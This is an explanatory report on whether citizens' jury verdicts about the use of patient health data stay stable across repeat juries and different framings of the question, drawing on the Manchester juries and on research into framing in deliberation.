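# How stable are citizens' jury verdicts on data use when the framing changes?

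## What a citizens' jury does, and what a stable verdict would be

A citizens' jury is a group of about 12 to 30 people, chosen to resemble the public, who spend several days hearing witnesses on a policy question, talk it over and then answer it. Some Australian researchers call it a community jury. Citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are all types of mini-public. All assume that a small group of ordinary people, given time and information, can show what the wider public would recommend if everyone had the same. A jury's *verdict* consists of its votes, the conditions it attaches and the reasons it gives.

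Health bodies and university researchers have asked juries who may use patient records and, more recently, how doctors may use artificial intelligence. Anyone who acts on a verdict assumes that it would have been similar with different jurors, question wording or experts. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption.

### Why health bodies put data questions to juries

Doctors and hospitals keep records to treat patients. *Secondary use* means using those records for anything other than the patient's own care, such as research or planning. Researchers in Wales, for instance, have studied the prescribing of sedatives to more than 300,000 children and young people. Asking each patient for permission would be slow, and some groups are often less likely to reply than others, which can make the findings misleading. Researchers therefore tend to prefer an *opt-out* system, which includes patients'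 data unless they refuse, to an *opt-in* system, which includes it only if they agree.

In many countries researchers may lawfully use records without consent if the records have no identifying details and the risk of re-identification is very low, but the public may not accept this use. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) uses "social licence" to mean what a society expects of an activity beyond obeying the law. The paper takes the term partly from writing on mining companies, which can hold every permit and still face protest and delay. Its case study is care.data, an English scheme to gather records from family doctors (GPs) into a national database.

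The scheme had a firm legal basis. A 2012 Act empowered a new national body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), to collect identifiable information from GPs, and GPs' contracts with the National Health Service (NHS) obliged them to supply it unless a patient opted out. Leaflets went to 26.5 million households but did not directly mention care.data, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. Carter and colleagues add that the leaflet covered the benefits of sharing but not the risks, came without an opt-out form, and could easily have been mistaken for junk mail. Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that the NHS suspended the scheme in February 2014. NHS England (2014) conceded that patients needed more time to learn about information sharing and their right to object.

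By April 2016, 2.2 per cent of more than 56 million patients had refused to let HSCIC pass on identifying information for purposes beyond their care (HSCIC, *Care Information Choices, England*, 2016). That July the government told Parliament that NHS England was closing the care.data programme (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2016). Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, had just proposed a new consent and opt-out model that went further than care.data's. People also resisted a later scheme for GP data in 2021, when more than 1.3 million opted out in a single month.

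About 98 per cent of patients had not opted out of care.data. They may have approved of it or never heard of it. It is hard to find out through an opinion survey because most people know little about the subject. *A State of the Nation* (2026), by Understanding Patient Data, a British group that tracks attitudes to health records, cites a survey in which 61 per cent said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. The group's own poll of 1,279 adults in May 2026, summarised in *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, found that 27 per cent thought they had opted out, while the official rate was 5.62 per cent. The official rate covers only England and only one of several ways to restrict the use of a record, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a good deal of confusion.

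Answers from people in this position can depend heavily on the form of the question. In 2024 an NHS England survey found that 83 per cent trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure. In the 2026 poll only 52 per cent were confident that the NHS had strong protections. The two surveys differed in date, wording and answer options. The NHS survey let people only agree or disagree, while the later poll also let them say they were unsure, and 27 per cent did. About a fifth gave a negative answer in both. Political scientists call opinions this weakly held "non-attitudes", which Laenen (2026), in *Framing social policy preferences*, traces to Philip Converse.

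A jury is supposed to avoid the problem by informing people before asking their opinion. It is expensive, involves very few people, and requires the organisers to make many decisions that a pollster never has to consider.

### The steps of a jury, and who decides at each

Two juries held in Manchester in January 2016 are a good example because their organisers published an unusually full account of who did what. The academic version is *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018). The sponsors' version is *Health Data on Trial* (2016), from the Health e-Research Centre (HeRC) at the University of Manchester.

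The **sponsor** picks the topic, pays for the jury, and decides what to do with the answer. In Manchester the sponsors were HeRC and a second university research centre, both with a direct interest in research on patient records. To limit the risk of bias, the organisers let them help write the question but kept them out of most other decisions.

The **charge** is the question a jury must answer, together with any answer options. A project board spent nine months on the Manchester charge. Jurors had to suppose that an NHS body wanted to link GP and hospital records, without names or addresses, for research and for checking the quality of care. The body would hold the linked records securely, though a small risk of identification would remain. Jurors had to decide whether the body should be allowed to create these records. They could answer yes, if it published its plans; yes, if patients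 could also opt out; yes, but only for patients who opted in; no; or something else in their own words. In a further question, they chose which of seven possible users, from NHS managers to an insurance company setting premiums, should have access.

**Recruitment.** The organisers decide what "resembling the public" means. In Manchester they set quotas for sex, age, ethnicity, education and prior views on privacy, and paid each juror £400 for the three days. More than 80 per cent of the jurors had answered an advertisement on a jobs website. Of all the applicants, 66 per cent leaned towards sharing data, against 52 per cent in a national survey. The quotas only partly corrected for this sort of imbalance because they ignored how strongly people held their views, and the pro-sharing jurors held theirs more strongly than a representative group would have. Organisers can also recruit by lottery.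 *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian jury on AI in health care that was recruited from 6,000 randomly chosen households, with a specialist agency selecting a balanced group from those who volunteered.

**Witnesses.** The organisers also choose and brief the witnesses. Manchester had two *impartial* witnesses, a GP and an official from the data protection regulator, who explained the facts about records and the law. Three *partial* witnesses followed: a researcher who argued for wider use, a privacy campaigner who argued for more patient control, and an ethicist who put arguments on both sides. An *oversight panel* of three outsiders checked the design, the choice of witnesses and the impartial witnesses' slides for bias, and got some of the materials changed. The panel was not fully independent,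 because one member also analysed the jurors' questionnaires and co-wrote the academic paper.

Facilitators set the timetable and the exercises. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation whose founder developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, designed most of the Manchester programme, and its director led the sessions. Jurors spent more than half their time in discussion, much of it in small groups whose members kept changing. For the question about access, they worked from prepared crib sheets on each possible user, and one person in each jury complained that the sheets favoured sharing.

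Jurors vote in a format that others choose. Before the Manchester jurors answered the main question, the facilitators broke it into three smaller ones: whether to allow the records at all, whether to give patients a choice, and whether that choice should be opt-in or opt-out. Jurors also ranked the reasons for each option, and each juror had three votes to spread over two or three reasons.

The lead facilitator put the draft report on a screen and edited it with the jurors until they accepted it as fair. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends something close to this. Under its criteria, which Frost and colleagues adapted for juries, members have the final say over the wording and the report must include minority views.

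HeRC acknowledged that critics could argue that almost any of these choices, down to a single bullet point on a witness's slide, was a way of steering the jury.

In a *deliberative poll*, the organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and then ask the original survey questions again. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?* reports more than 150 uses, with typical samples of about 200 to 466 people. Unlike jurors, participants do not have to agree on anything or draft a report. The result is the change in their individual answers, which is easier to analyse statistically than a jury's verdict but less informative about the conditions people would attach.

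### Two kinds of framing

Framing a question means choosing one of several possible descriptions of it. *Equivalence framing* presents the same facts or options in different words. Suppose a hospital wants to share records with researchers, and somebody could trace one record in every thousand back to a patient. The organisers could tell jurors that 999 patients in every thousand would stay anonymous, or that one in every thousand could be identified. Anyone who knows one of these facts can work out the other.

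*Emphasis framing* draws attention to some considerations rather than others. The same hospital could ask whether it should share records to help researchers detect cancer earlier, or whether it should share them even though some patients could be identified. Both questions describe the plan fairly, but neither can be deduced from the other.

Replacing an opt-out with an opt-in changes the policy itself, so it is neither kind of framing. Patients who never respond are in the database under an opt-out but not under an opt-in.

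Equivalence framing does affect people who answer alone. In the best-known experiment, participants choose between a programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 people from a disease and a gamble with the same average result. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies of this type, in which 63 per cent chose the certain option when the wording described lives saved and 41 per cent when it described deaths. Emphasis framing is harder to summarise. Laenen reviewed 167 experimental studies of opinion on social policy, most of them closer to emphasis than to equivalence framing, and concluded that people are neither completely malleable nor immune to framing. The effect depends on the frame, the audience, the speaker and the setting.

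### What "stable" could mean

A sponsor might want to know whether the same design would give the same verdict with new jurors. Researchers test this with *repeat juries*, which keep the charge, witnesses and facilitators and change only the jurors. The Manchester pair was one such test. If the verdicts differ, the result depended on who the jurors were or how their discussion happened to go.

A sponsor might also ask whether the same question in other words would give the same verdict. If a jury approves the hospital's plan when told that 999 patients stay anonymous, but would have refused it if told that one could be identified, whoever drafted the sentence has in effect chosen the verdict. The plan is the same in both cases, so jurors have no reason to treat them differently. Such a jury violates what decision theorists call *description invariance*, the principle that a preference should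 not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that the principle has exceptions, because a person can rationally value one act differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same act. His example is Agamemnon, who can see killing Iphigenia as obeying a goddess or as murdering his daughter, and has different reasons to consider under each description. Kühberger finds this much less persuasive for a pair such as "70 per cent success" and "30 per cent failure", and the hospital's one in a thousand is of that type. A better defence of the jurors is that listeners also draw conclusions from how something is phrased. Stressing the one identifiable patient may sound like a warning, and a juror who takes it as one is responding to a signal, even if the organisers didn't mean to send it.

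Another question is whether *a different but defensible design* would give the same verdict. Many designs are defensible. The Manchester process offered jurors a list of answers and took three days. The Australian AI jury answered an open question about the circumstances, if any, in which health services should use AI to diagnose disease, and ran for 18 days, mostly online. Frost and colleagues accept that no process is entirely free of framing, so they aim for a suitably broad question and as little influence as possible for people with a stake in the answer.

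A verdict may reasonably change between two defensible designs. Suppose the second charge mentions that companies will pay for access, and jurors who would otherwise have said a plain yes now demand a ban on resale. They have responded to relevant new information, and the first design deserves the criticism for leaving it out. But a jury hears evidence for days. If the witnesses had already discussed company access at length, mentioning it in the charge would make it more prominent without adding information, and a large swing would look much more like the fault in the hospital example.

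### What exactly has to stay the same

Two verdicts can agree on one of three levels and differ on another. The most basic level is the *general principle*. In Manchester, 33 of the 34 jurors ended up supporting the use of records for purposes such as research. The second level is the *conditions*. Jurors wanted the NHS to tell patients about the scheme and let them opt out, and they wanted data users to show a public benefit. The third level is the *vote counts*. Across the two juries, 24 jurors voted for opt-out, six for opt-in and three for publishing the plans with no patient choice.

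A reversal on the principle would stop a sponsor's scheme, and a change in the conditions would mean redesigning it. Vote counts can change a good deal without either happening. In the first Manchester jury, all 17 members voted to allow the records, and eight of them said publishing the plans would be enough. When the same people answered the full question at the end, only two still chose that option.

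Some of the difference in vote counts between juries is also due to chance. Suppose that 70 per cent of the public would favour an opt-out after hearing the evidence, and that 17 jurors are drawn at random from that public and make up their minds independently. The expected number in favour is 0.7 × 17, or about 12, with a standard deviation of √(17 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 1.9. Two such juries would differ by three votes or more roughly one time in three, even with identical design and wording. Real jurors talk to each other, and if that tends to make them agree, the gap between juries will often be wider.

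## What happens when the same jury is run again with different people

HeRC and its partners ran the Manchester jury twice in January 2016, a week apart. HeRC said the second run was meant to "validate the outcomes of the process". Many of the same organisers held two more repeat juries on health data in 2017 and three in 2021. Altogether, 123 people completed the seven juries.

### Three sets of repeat juries

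The two 2016 juries, which considered linked GP and hospital records, began with similar views. Nine members of the first and ten of the second leaned towards sharing data before they heard any evidence.

The two 2017 juries worked for Connected Health Cities, a government-funded programme in the north of England that used patient data to improve services and help digital health businesses grow. Eighteen jurors in Manchester and, a week later, 18 in York judged eight examples of data use (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019, *Commercial use of health data*). Four were projects the programme was planning, such as studying ambulance and hospital data to help paramedics recognise strokes. The other four were possible commercial uses. In one, a software company would train a program to help diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and in another, a chain of health clubs would work out which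 types of member were most at risk of a heart attack. Jurors could call each example acceptable or unacceptable, or say they were unsure.

The three 2021 juries met online between March and May. NIHR ARC-GM, a publicly funded health research partnership in Greater Manchester, commissioned them with the NHS's technology unit and the National Data Guardian. The jurors considered schemes that relied on temporary legal powers called COPI notices, which let health bodies share confidential patient information for the COVID-19 response without consent. One scheme added details from the GP records of more than 50 million people to the Summary Care Record, a short record that other NHS staff can consult. The NHS COVID-19 Data Store gathered patient data from many sources in one place and ran on software from companies including Palantir. OpenSAFELY, developed by a consortium that included the University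 of Oxford, let researchers analyse GP records without taking copies away. For each scheme, jurors said whether they supported its introduction, how long it should continue, and who should make that decision.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where jurors lived | Greater Manchester (both juries) | North-west England; north-east England | All of England; Greater Manchester; Sussex |
| Jurors who finished | 17, 17 | 18, 18 | 17, 18, 18 |
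| Length | 3 days | 4 days | 8 part-days online, 36 hours in all |
| Witnesses | Same people, live each time | Same people, live each time | Same recorded talks, with questions from each jury |

The next table shows how many jurors favoured each proposal. The 2016 figures in the first two rows come from votes the jurors took while writing their reports, and those in the rows on access come from questionnaires they filled in alone at the end. The 2017 figures come from similar questionnaires.

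| Proposal | Jury 1 | Jury 2 | Jury 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** (17 and 17 jurors) | | | |
| Create the linked records | 17 | 13 | |
| Opt-out rather than opt-in | 16 | 12 | |
| Access for university researchers | 15 | 14 | |
| Access for a drug company studying an untreatable genetic disease | 12 | 10 | |
| Access for local authorities planning care homes | 10 | 6 | |
| Access for a company comparing hospitals' surgical deaths | 10 | 6 | |
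| Access for an insurer setting premiums | 3 | 1 | |
| **2017** (Manchester 18, York 18) | | | |
| Helping paramedics recognise strokes | 17 | 18 | |
| Finding frail elderly patients who need extra care | 9 | 13 | |
| Improving care for alcohol-related problems | 13 | 16 | |
| Planning for demand on emergency departments | 10 | 13 | |
| Drug company studying diabetes prescriptions | 13 | 14 | |
| Software to help diagnose sepsis | 15 | 15 | |
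| Fitness app | 1 | 1 | |
| Health club chain | 0 | 0 | |
| **2021** (England 17, Greater Manchester 18, Sussex 18) | | | |
| Keep the Data Store as long as it is valuable | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Keep OpenSAFELY as long as it is valuable | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Independent group decides OpenSAFELY's future | 7 | 15 | 3 |

### The same order, different totals

Within each set, the juries ranked the proposals in much the same order. Both 2016 juries placed university researchers well above the drug company, and the insurer last. In 2017 the stroke project came first in both cities, and the fitness app and the health clubs came last. All three juries in 2021 gave more votes to keeping OpenSAFELY than to keeping the Data Store.

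The two 2016 juries reached opposite verdicts on some proposals in the middle of the ranking. These verdicts come from votes the jurors took for their written reports, and the totals differ slightly from those in the questionnaires. HeRC and Jefferson Center's *Manchester Citizens' Jury on Patient Health Records* (2016) records ten votes in the first jury for giving local authority planners access, and a second report with the same title records eight in the second. Nine votes make a majority of 17, so the planners were on the first jury's list of organisations that should have access and on the second jury's list of those that should not. The juries also split on the company comparing surgical deaths, which got 11 votes in the first and seven in the second.

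The frailty project of 2017 would have used hospital, GP and social care data to help GPs find elderly patients who needed extra care. Tully and colleagues conclude that most jurors found all four of the planned projects acceptable. That is true of the 36 jurors taken together, 22 of whom accepted the frailty project. But exactly half of the Manchester jurors accepted it, so that jury alone would not have shown a majority in favour.

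These gaps opened during the juries, so recruitment does not explain them in any simple way. At the start of the 2016 process, four members of the first jury and six of the second would have given local authorities access. By the end, support in the first jury had risen to ten. In the second, three people changed from no to yes and three from yes to no, so the total stayed at six. Before hearing the evidence in 2017, 16 Manchester jurors and 14 York jurors accepted the frailty project, but by the end support was much lower in Manchester than in York.

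On other proposals, the evidence and discussion brought the juries together. Support for the sepsis software rose from eight in Manchester and five in York to 15 in each. Nine people across the two cities initially accepted the health club proposal, and none did by the end. In the 2016 juries, support for university researchers rose from nine to 15 in one group and began and ended at 14 in the other.

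Whether the two juries agreed seems to have depended on whether jurors focused on the same feature of the proposal. With the health clubs, jurors in both cities saw a company profiting and little gain for patients. The frailty project raised several separate worries, and Tully and colleagues report that much of the discussion was about how the NHS would deliver the extra care rather than the use of data. One Manchester juror thought the project might be pointless when resources were already so short, and another came to see the service as intrusive and hurtful to old people's pride. In Manchester's report on the planned projects, the top drawback was a lack of money to put findings into practice, with 13 votes. York's jurors gave the same drawback seven votes, placing it below data breaches and low public awareness. The votes are what one would expect if the worry about money caused the gap,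 but they don't prove that it did.

The evidence also differed slightly. In 2017 the organisers introduced *balancing witnesses*, who questioned other witnesses on the jury's behalf. The witnesses had already been through these exchanges once before they appeared in York, and several York jurors said the exchanges seemed rehearsed. Any suspicion this caused can't explain the difference in votes, because York's jurors were at least as favourable as Manchester's on all eight examples.

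### What divided the 2021 juries

Laverty, Jones and colleagues explain in *The power and promise of transparency* that the organisers recorded the witnesses' presentations at the first 2021 jury and replayed them to the others. The juries therefore heard identical talks, without the slight changes in a speaker's wording or mood that may have contributed to variation in the earlier pairs, though answers to questions could still differ.

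Support for keeping the Data Store for as long as it was valuable was 82 per cent (14 of 17) in the all-England jury, 56 per cent (10 of 18) in Greater Manchester and 39 per cent (7 of 18) in Sussex. The combined count, 31 of 53, matches the overall figure of 58 per cent in NIHR ARC-GM's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*.

The other votes don't suggest that the Sussex jury was generally more sceptical than the all-England jury. More people in Sussex were "very much in support" of the original decisions to introduce the Data Store, OpenSAFELY and two products within the Data Store, one that forecast demand on hospitals and one that helped to manage vaccination. The numbers were seven in Sussex and three in the all-England jury for the Data Store, and 16 and 11 for OpenSAFELY. Yet fewer people in Sussex wanted each of the four to continue for as long as it was valuable.

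A juror can approve of an emergency measure and still want it to end. Laverty and colleagues observed a Sussex juror who was broadly supportive but added, "I don't like the emergency powers; there is less scrutiny because of them." The answer options may also have widened the gap. Between three and five Sussex jurors chose "something else" on every question about duration, and nobody in the all-England jury did. Some of those Sussex jurors may have wanted a scheme to continue under conditions that the list did not offer. If all three who chose "something else" for the Data Store meant that, support in Sussex would rise from seven to ten.

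The juries differed most over who should decide OpenSAFELY's future. An independent group of experts and lay people received seven of the 17 votes in the all-England jury, 15 of 18 in Greater Manchester and three of 18 in Sussex. Parliament also received seven votes in the all-England jury. In Sussex the most popular answer was "someone else", with eight votes.

The pattern extended beyond OpenSAFELY. Across the three main schemes, the all-England jurors cast 27 of their 51 votes for Parliament, while the Sussex jurors cast six of 54, according to the results NIHR ARC-GM published for each jury. Only about 6 per cent of votes across the three juries were for leaving the decision to the minister or organisation responsible for the scheme.

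In their summary of the findings, the commissioners go further and say that most jurors believed an independent body of experts and lay people should review the schemes. That describes Greater Manchester's vote on OpenSAFELY well, but in the all-England jury the independent body won 16 of 51 votes across the three schemes, and in Sussex 19 of 54. The summary would fit these two juries only if many of those who voted for Parliament or "someone else" also had an independent review in mind.

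Local circumstances may have played a part. Greater Manchester had relatively heavy pandemic restrictions and Sussex had relatively light ones. The last jury also met when vaccination was further advanced, and a Sussex juror complained that the emergency powers were still in force although everyone was getting vaccinated. With one jury from each area, nobody can separate the effects of place, timing and how each group's discussions happened to go.

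### The reasons the juries gave

The juries' reasons were more alike than their votes. In 2016 the leading argument for linked records in both juries was that more complete data would give more reliable evidence. It received 16 votes in the first jury and 11 in the second. In both juries, supporters' top two reasons for an opt-out were that more people would be included and that asking everyone to opt in would take too much time and money. The members who wanted opt-in, five of them in the second jury, thought that having to ask permission would force the NHS to explain the scheme to the public, an argument the majority did not share.

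Four people in the second jury initially voted against creating the records, and the others were in favour. Only one of the four chose "no" on the full question later. The four had objected mainly because they could not tell who would regulate access. According to Tully and colleagues, most jurors in both groups, whichever way they voted, mentioned this lack of transparency as the main argument against the records.

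Both juries said that an organisation seeking access should show a public benefit, prove that it needed the data and have a record of keeping data safe. They applied these tests to the same local authority planners and reached opposite decisions. The second jury doubted that the rejected organisations had shown the records to be relevant to their work, or that all of them could be trusted to put the public before profit. A sponsor can learn from either jury that public benefit matters, but not whether planning care homes is enough of a benefit.

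In 2017, the Manchester and York juries shared their leading reasons but differed on others. Each juror had three votes, as in 2016, so each jury had 54 to give to its reasons. The worry that the commercial examples served profit rather than the public received 25 votes in each city. Better care or health outcomes was the top benefit of the planned projects in both, with 24 votes in Manchester and 26 in York. York's jurors also gave 12 votes to the fear that doctors would come to rely too much on technology, which was not among the drawbacks Manchester's jurors chose.

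The Data Store was the most striking case of two juries giving the same reasons but voting differently. The all-England jury's main objections were poor communication with the public (15 votes) and reliance on international companies (12). The Sussex jury had the same two in reverse order, with 18 votes for the companies' reputations and the secrecy around their role, and 16 for poor communication. Both juries also noted that the COPI notices were temporary and that the Data Store would need a new legal basis to continue. But 14 of the 17 all-England jurors wanted to keep the Data Store for as long as it was valuable, compared with 7 of the 18 in Sussex.

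Laverty and colleagues found similar agreement in the jurors' conversations. Observers sat in on the small groups and took roughly 288 sets of field notes. In all three juries they heard calls for transparency, confusion over how many organisations held the data, and distrust of politicians. Sussex jurors talked more about the tension between the common good and individual rights, and some feared that others would dismiss them as conspiracy theorists for raising it.

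This agreement may not provide much independent confirmation, because all the juries in a set heard the same witnesses, and some of their reasons rest on facts they could only have learned from those witnesses. For example, one objection to the enlarged Summary Care Record was that staff had used the extra information for only about a quarter of patients. It won four votes in the all-England jury. NIHR ARC-GM's *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens’ Juries* (2021), the report of the Greater Manchester jury, lists the same point as three-quarters unused, also with four votes.

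Facilitators also affect the wording of the reports. The two 2016 reports introduce their criteria for access with an identical sentence, although the juries never met. The facilitator who drafted the second report on the screen had presumably kept the wording from the first, and the second group accepted it. Nothing suggests that the jurors disagreed with the criteria, which resemble those in other research on public attitudes. But two reports from the same facilitator will look more alike than the two groups' unprompted views would.

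However, juries that hear the same witnesses do not necessarily adopt those witnesses' recommendations. The witness in favour of the Summary Care Record argued that the organisation responsible for it should decide the scheme's future, and the witness who challenged it recommended an independent advisory group. Nine of the 17 all-England jurors chose Parliament instead.

### What chance alone would produce

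Chance can shift the vote totals, as in the earlier example of two juries of 17, and it can also change which side wins. The calculations below use the published counts but are this report's own, not the juries' organisers'.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the public would say yes to a proposal after hearing the evidence, and that 18 jurors are a random draw from that public, each deciding independently. The probability that exactly *k* of them say yes is

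C(18, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(18 − *k*),

where C(18, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 18. Adding up the results for *k* = 0 to 8 gives the chance of a majority for no, which is about 13 per cent. A 9–9 tie has a probability of about 13 per cent as well. That leaves 74 per cent for the "right" verdict, a majority for yes. Two such juries will both return a yes majority only 54 per cent of the time, and about one pair in five will return opposite majorities.

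If 80 per cent of the public would say yes, about one jury in a thousand would have a no majority and about three in a thousand would tie. A single jury of 18 is therefore a dependable guide to which side the majority is on when opinion is lopsided, but a poor one when it is fairly even. This difference alone would make the verdicts on the stroke project and the health clubs repeat, and those on frailty and local authorities vary.

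Luck could also explain the size of the gaps in both pairs of juries, although it is not the only possible explanation. Of all 36 jurors who voted on the frailty project, 61 per cent accepted it. If that were the underlying level of support, two juries of 18 would differ by four votes or more a little less than one time in four. The odds for the local authority vote are about the same. The votes on creating linked records were 17–0 and 13–4. If those 34 ballots were shuffled and dealt into two piles of 17, all four noes would land in the same pile about one time in ten.

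A *chi-squared test* compares the 2021 juries' actual votes with those expected if all three juries had the same underlying level of support. Of the 53 jurors, 31 wanted to keep the Data Store for as long as it was valuable. At that rate, the expected yes votes are 9.9, 10.5 and 10.5, while the actual numbers were 14, 10 and 7. For each of the six cells (yes and no in each jury), the difference between the actual and expected count is squared and divided by the expected count. The results add up to about 6.9. The test has two *degrees of freedom*, because the overall total and two juries' yes votes determine the third. If underlying support were the same, chance would produce a figure of 6.9 or more about 3 per cent of the time.

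The same calculation for the independent group and OpenSAFELY gives about 16.4, which chance would match or exceed roughly three times in 10,000.

Both figures overstate the case, because these two questions stand out among the 13 multiple-choice questions that jurors answered about the schemes. If all 13 were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result as extreme as the Data Store's would be about a third. OpenSAFELY's result is harder to attribute to chance, because its probability stays below 2 per cent even when multiplied by 57, the total number of answer options across the 13 questions.

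The juries were also only approximately random samples. The organisers set quotas for age, education and prior views on data sharing, which probably made the juries somewhat more alike than random draws would be. But in 2021 they recruited from three areas. If people in Sussex hold different opinions from people in Greater Manchester, two accurate juries should disagree, and the test cannot distinguish that from disagreement caused by an unreliable method.

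Tully and colleagues would object to this kind of comparison, because they regard a jury's findings as qualitative and do not intend them to generalise statistically. They think readers should look at the process and the reasons and judge for themselves how far the conclusions apply to other settings. This is a fair account of how the written reasons can be used, but it fits less well with how organisers publish results. The 2021 jury reports and the summary for policymakers include percentages, and many readers will take "58 per cent of jurors" as a rough estimate of opinion beyond those 53 people. The aim of validating an outcome with a second jury also implies some standard for how close the two results must be, and the 2018 paper doesn't give one.

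### Jurors influence one another

The calculations so far assume that the 18 jurors form their opinions independently. But a persuasive member may win over half the room, or a worry raised early may influence the rest of the discussion. Statisticians call the resulting similarity among people who deliberated together *clustering*.

The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups rather than within them. If ρ is 0, knowing one juror's answer doesn't help you predict the answers of others on the same jury. If ρ is 1, every jury is unanimous, so 18 jurors provide no more information than one.

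The effect on a jury's reliability depends on its size, *m*, through a quantity called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a jury's result. Suppose, for illustration, that a jury has 18 members and that ρ, the correlation between verdicts within a jury, is 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 17 × 0.1 = 2.7, so the jury is about as informative as between six and seven people deciding independently (18 ÷ 2.7). Two or three juries are far too few to estimate ρ with any confidence, and it probably varies from question to question.

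In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of the public would say yes, even this modest clustering raises the chance that a jury of 18 has a majority for no from 13 per cent to about 26 per cent. It also weakens the tests on the 2021 juries. Dividing each chi-squared figure by the design effect gives a rough correction. The Data Store's figure falls from 6.9 to 2.6, which chance would equal or exceed 28 per cent of the time. OpenSAFELY's falls from 16.4 to 6.1, which chance would equal or exceed just under 5 per cent of the time, before any allowance for picking the largest gap.

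Clustering would change the explanation for the OpenSAFELY disagreement, though the disagreement would be just as real for a sponsor. The verdicts might differ because each jury had its own conversation, even if the three publics hold much the same views. Recruiting more people to a single jury does little to fix this, since they would all join the same conversation. With a within-jury correlation (ρ) of 0.1, one jury of 54 gives about as much information as nine independent people, while three separate juries of 18 give about as much as 20.

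### Which parts of the verdict repeated

Juries run again with different people agreed on the general principle every time. Both 2016 juries backed linked records, both 2017 juries accepted commercial use of health data where patients clearly stood to gain, and large majorities of the all-England and Sussex juries supported the decision to introduce the Data Store (15 of 17 and 15 of 18). The juries also agreed on the broad conditions of public benefit, openness about who uses the data and, in 2016, a right to opt out. Their order of preference among different uses was almost as consistent. Shared witnesses and facilitators will have helped produce this agreement, and the Australian juries provide evidence on whether it holds with different organisers.

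Vote totals differed between juries where opinion was divided, and in 2016 the list of approved users changed with them. The juries also disagreed about which institution should be in charge, though they agreed that the minister should not be.

The 2021 juries have had some influence on policy. NIHR ARC-GM notes that a government-commissioned review by Goldacre and Morley in April 2022 cited them extensively as evidence that the public understands and strongly supports secure research platforms. Support was consistent across the juries, with 46 of the 53 jurors, and at least three-quarters of each jury, wanting to keep OpenSAFELY for as long as it was valuable. But the juries differed on who should oversee it. The first chose "Parliament or an independent group", the second "an independent group" and the third "someone else".

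## How the question and the answer options shape the verdict

All the juries in a set answered the same charge, so we can't tell from their results what a different charge would have produced. The 2016 juries offer some evidence, because their members answered one question in two forms. The concern that wording shapes the verdict applies to any group of citizens answering a question someone else wrote.

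### Frames that come before the discussion

Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, uses the term "deliberative frame" for the organisers' account of what an issue is about, what is at stake and which options exist. Such an account usually also implies other things, such as a cause, a culprit and a remedy, and it can do so without anyone intending it. Barisione argues that a frame can decide the outcome even when the materials are formally balanced, the participants notice nothing and the organisers mean well.

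The main example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent over two days, the largest shift on any of the dozens of opinion questions. The briefing document set out four approaches to pensions, with the arguments for and against each in adjoining columns. But it opened by explaining that Europe was ageing, leaving fewer workers to pay for pensions, and one of its discussion questions took for granted the need to avoid "unbearably high contributions and tax rates". Only the last four of its 18 arguments dealt with fairness, hardship or personal risk.

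Barisione therefore distinguishes counterarguments from competing frames, or "counterframes". A participant who doubts that later retirement would save much money is making a counterargument, because they still judge the policy by its effect on public finances. A participant who says that pensions are a promise to people who have already worked for them is offering a counterframe, a different standard for judging the policy. The Brussels document gave equal space to both sides of the financial argument but mentioned the promise only at the end. Similarly, a jury on health data could hear excellent speakers disagree about how much research a database would support, without hearing anyone ask whether the NHS has the right to share what patients tell their doctors in confidence.

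Barisione concedes that reading the documents can't measure a frame's effect. People may have changed their minds because the case for later retirement was good, and it would take an experiment to find out. The frame also didn't persuade everyone, as 42 per cent were still opposed at the end.

*Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change* (Blue and Dale, 2016) describes the problem from the organisers' side. Dale was a lead designer and facilitator of a 2012 panel in Edmonton, Canada, where 56 residents met for six days to advise the city on energy. The residents worked from the city's discussion paper. The facilitators wanted them to be free to go beyond it, but the background document the team added also treated climate change as a matter of energy and emissions. Some residents complained of hearing only one side. 94 per cent backed the discussion paper's goals and actions,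 and the city council later adopted a strategy that included the panel's recommendations.

In 2014, a local water council sponsored a one-day panel on water in southern Alberta. The council had no policy on climate change and left the framing to the organisers, who offered the 33 participants three descriptions of climate change: a problem people can solve by cutting emissions, an issue of justice, and a force of nature beyond human control. At the start, almost two-thirds chose the first and only two people chose the last, but by the end social justice had become the main theme. Blue and Dale think this happened partly because the organisers had put justice on the list. The council had asked for practical steps it could take itself, but it got a wide range of recommendations, many of them for other institutions.

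The two panels differed in topic, length and recruitment, so comparing them does not test the effect of framing. They do illustrate the trade-off a sponsor faces in setting the question. Edmonton got advice it could use because it had already narrowed the question, but that also means the advice gives little evidence of whether residents would have chosen that approach themselves.

### The reply that every question has a frame

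Barnes (2026), in *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation*, writes that the framing of a guiding question "is never neutral", and few practitioners would disagree. Offering several frames doesn't make the process neutral, because organisers still have to choose them, as they did for the water panel. If the only objection is that organisers chose the framing, it applies equally to every jury, opinion poll and referendum.

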